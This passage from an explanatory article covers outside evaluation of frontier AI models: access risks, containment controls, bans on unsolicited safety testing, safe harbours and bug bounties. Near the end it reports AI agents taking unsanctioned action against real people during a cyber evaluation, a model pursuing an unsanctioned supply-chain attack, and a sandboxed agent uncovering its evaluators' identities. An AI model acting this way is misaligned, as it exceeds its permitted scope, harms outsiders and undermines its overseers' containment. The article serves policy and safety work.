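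### Leaks and overworked staff

Deeper access means more can leak. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model and probes its classifiers will have a list of weaknesses that attackers would want. Token probabilities can reveal details of the model's size and architecture. Someone who works for several AI companies may unintentionally carry knowledge between them, and a dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks unlikely but take them seriously.

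A more ordinary problem is the strain on the company's staff, who have to set up accounts, prepare documents and answer questions, often just before a release. The paper recommends appointing one liaison to handle communication and adopting shared standards so that each evaluation doesn't begin with a new negotiation.

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, examine the security risks in more detail. They wrote the report for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, after three workshops and consultations involving 39 experts. One of their examples is LLaMA, a model whose weights Meta gave to approved researchers in February 2023. The full weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. An evaluator who tests a hosted model through an endpoint never holds the weights, so this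 kind of leak can't happen.

The RUSI report rates each type of access against each security risk. "High" means that an attack would be much harder without that access. Some of the ratings are:

| What the evaluator can reach | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to requests | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low |
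| Model internals, read only | High | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Model internals, with changes allowed | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Evaluation data and results | Not applicable | Low | Medium | High |

The ability to change a model's internals carries the most risk overall, but the risk of leaked findings is easier to overlook. A spreadsheet of harmful requests that got past the filters is small, easy to email and useful to an attacker, so evaluators need to protect their findings as carefully as their logins.

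Hurel and colleagues call these ratings indicative and base them on expert judgement, published research and reported incidents. Google, whose models outsiders evaluate, supported the project. The ratings cover only the dangers of giving access and leave out dangers that go unnoticed when evaluators have too little access. A company could use the table to justify refusing almost any request, although Hurel and colleagues argue for more access with better controls.

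The RUSI report by Hurel and colleagues adopts the labels AL1, AL2 and AL3 to encourage shared terminology, but it defines them differently from Charnock and colleagues, who include the system prompt and the model's raw reasoning in AL1. The RUSI report places both in AL2. An evaluator promised "AL1 access" could therefore expect this material and not receive it. Until the definitions agree, contracts should list what the evaluator will get.

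### Containing the evaluator and the model

Suppose an organisation sends five people to test a helpful-only model. Under the controls the two papers recommend, the provider would screen the five and assess their organisation's security before giving them access. Each person would get a separate temporary account, protected by a physical security key and limited to the functions the test requires.

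Outside evaluators would normally work through an endpoint set up for the evaluation. For the most sensitive material, the provider could use a room on its premises, with escorts and no wireless connections for outside devices, or a secure enclave (a sealed-off part of a computer that protects the data inside it). Logs would record who connected and what they did. When the agreed period ended, the accounts would expire automatically, the evaluators would delete the provider's data, and somebody would check for dormant accounts. The contract could also require the team to report any dangerous ability it found within a set number of hours.

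Logging and expiry dates can both interfere with good testing. If the staff who train the model can read the evaluator's questions in the logs, the company could train its next version to pass, so the logs should be open to security staff but not to training staff. Expiry dates can prevent anyone from repeating a disputed test, which is why Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to have lasting access to the same version. The provider can close the accounts on time and still keep the old version available for a later, separate evaluation.

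These measures do not contain the model itself. AISI disclosed in an incident report that AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation in 2026. In October, it published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (one that reaches a target through software or suppliers it relies on). AISI has since changed the security of its evaluations and says work remains.

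In April, AISI put an AI agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software, to see what it could learn. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its human operators.

Staff screening and expiring passwords would not have prevented the 2026 incident, because the evaluators were honest. The RUSI report mentions misbehaving models but concentrates on what people do with their access. Evaluators testing agents with hacking skills also need a test network with no open route to the internet and a monitor that can stop a run immediately.

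### Researchers without an invitation

Most researchers have no contract with a provider and work from ordinary accounts. Since at least October 2025, OpenAI's usage policies have banned "unsolicited safety testing" and, separately, circumventing its safeguards. A chemistry lecturer who tested whether a student could get nerve-agent instructions from the tutoring app's model would break these rules.

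The lecturer's requests would also look like an attacker's. When an organisation repeatedly sends high-risk requests, OpenAI warns it and may then cut off its access to the model, so a whole laboratory could lose its account because of one person's experiment. Milder tests can cause trouble too. OpenAI flagged the account of the Canadian researchers who studied fine-tuning because of a few political questions.

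The ban has some justification, since attackers can pose as researchers and publishing a working jailbreak before the provider has fixed it puts others at risk. OpenAI also lets people appeal its decisions and grants exceptions case by case, but this means the company being tested chooses who tests it.

Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) instead proposes a safe harbour to protect people who test AI systems in good faith. It follows a March 2024 open letter from the same team, signed by over 350 researchers and advocates, that also called for one. The team pointed out that people who look for flaws in ordinary software already have voluntary promises from companies, established rules for disclosing flaws, and safeguards from the US Department of Justice.

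In July 2023, many AI companies committed at the White House to encourage outsiders to find and report problems. Stanford HAI then reviewed seven leading developers and found that none offered them comprehensive protection. Some companies paid for reports of security flaws, but their terms prohibited safety research, and companies had suspended researchers who reported problems.

A provider can offer a safe harbour without loosening any safeguard. An attacker could claim the same protection as a researcher, but the classifiers stay on, and the provider can still suspend a suspicious account while it investigates. The safe harbour changes the outcome only for someone who can show that they kept the harmful material private and reported the flaw promptly. An attacker might gain a little time by pretending to be a researcher, so the provider should keep the account suspended until it has seen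 the evidence.

### What has changed since 2024

Researchers now have more official ways to report a jailbreak. Bug bounties, which reward outsiders for finding flaws, have spread from ordinary software to AI safeguards. Anthropic, for example, has offered cash prizes for beating its classifiers. On 30 June 2026, the day before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic announced a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks. It also said it was creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. Anthropic did not promise payment or legal protection in the announcement.

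A programme like this is useful for the problems it covers, but the provider chooses those problems. The HackerOne programme covers only cyber jailbreaks of one model. A researcher who finds that Fable 5 gives dangerous advice to suicidal teenagers would have to report it some other way and hope that the report is considered fairly.

Invited evaluators have gained more. Anthropic has promised the US government early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, along with staff support and computing power for testing. It will also share new safeguards it builds after a serious jailbreak, so that officials can test them independently. In Europe, companies that signed the code of practice have committed to giving independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. Hurel and colleagues list safe-harbour terms among the clauses an evaluation contract could include, which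 would help people who already have a contract.

OpenAI still bans unsolicited testing. The ban makes sense for tests with the safeguards off, which need the provider's cooperation anyway. It is much harder to defend for tests with the safeguards on, because the researcher needs only the access that paying customers already have. OpenAI could allow those tests without prior permission if researchers register the account they use, report what they find and wait for a fix before publishing details.
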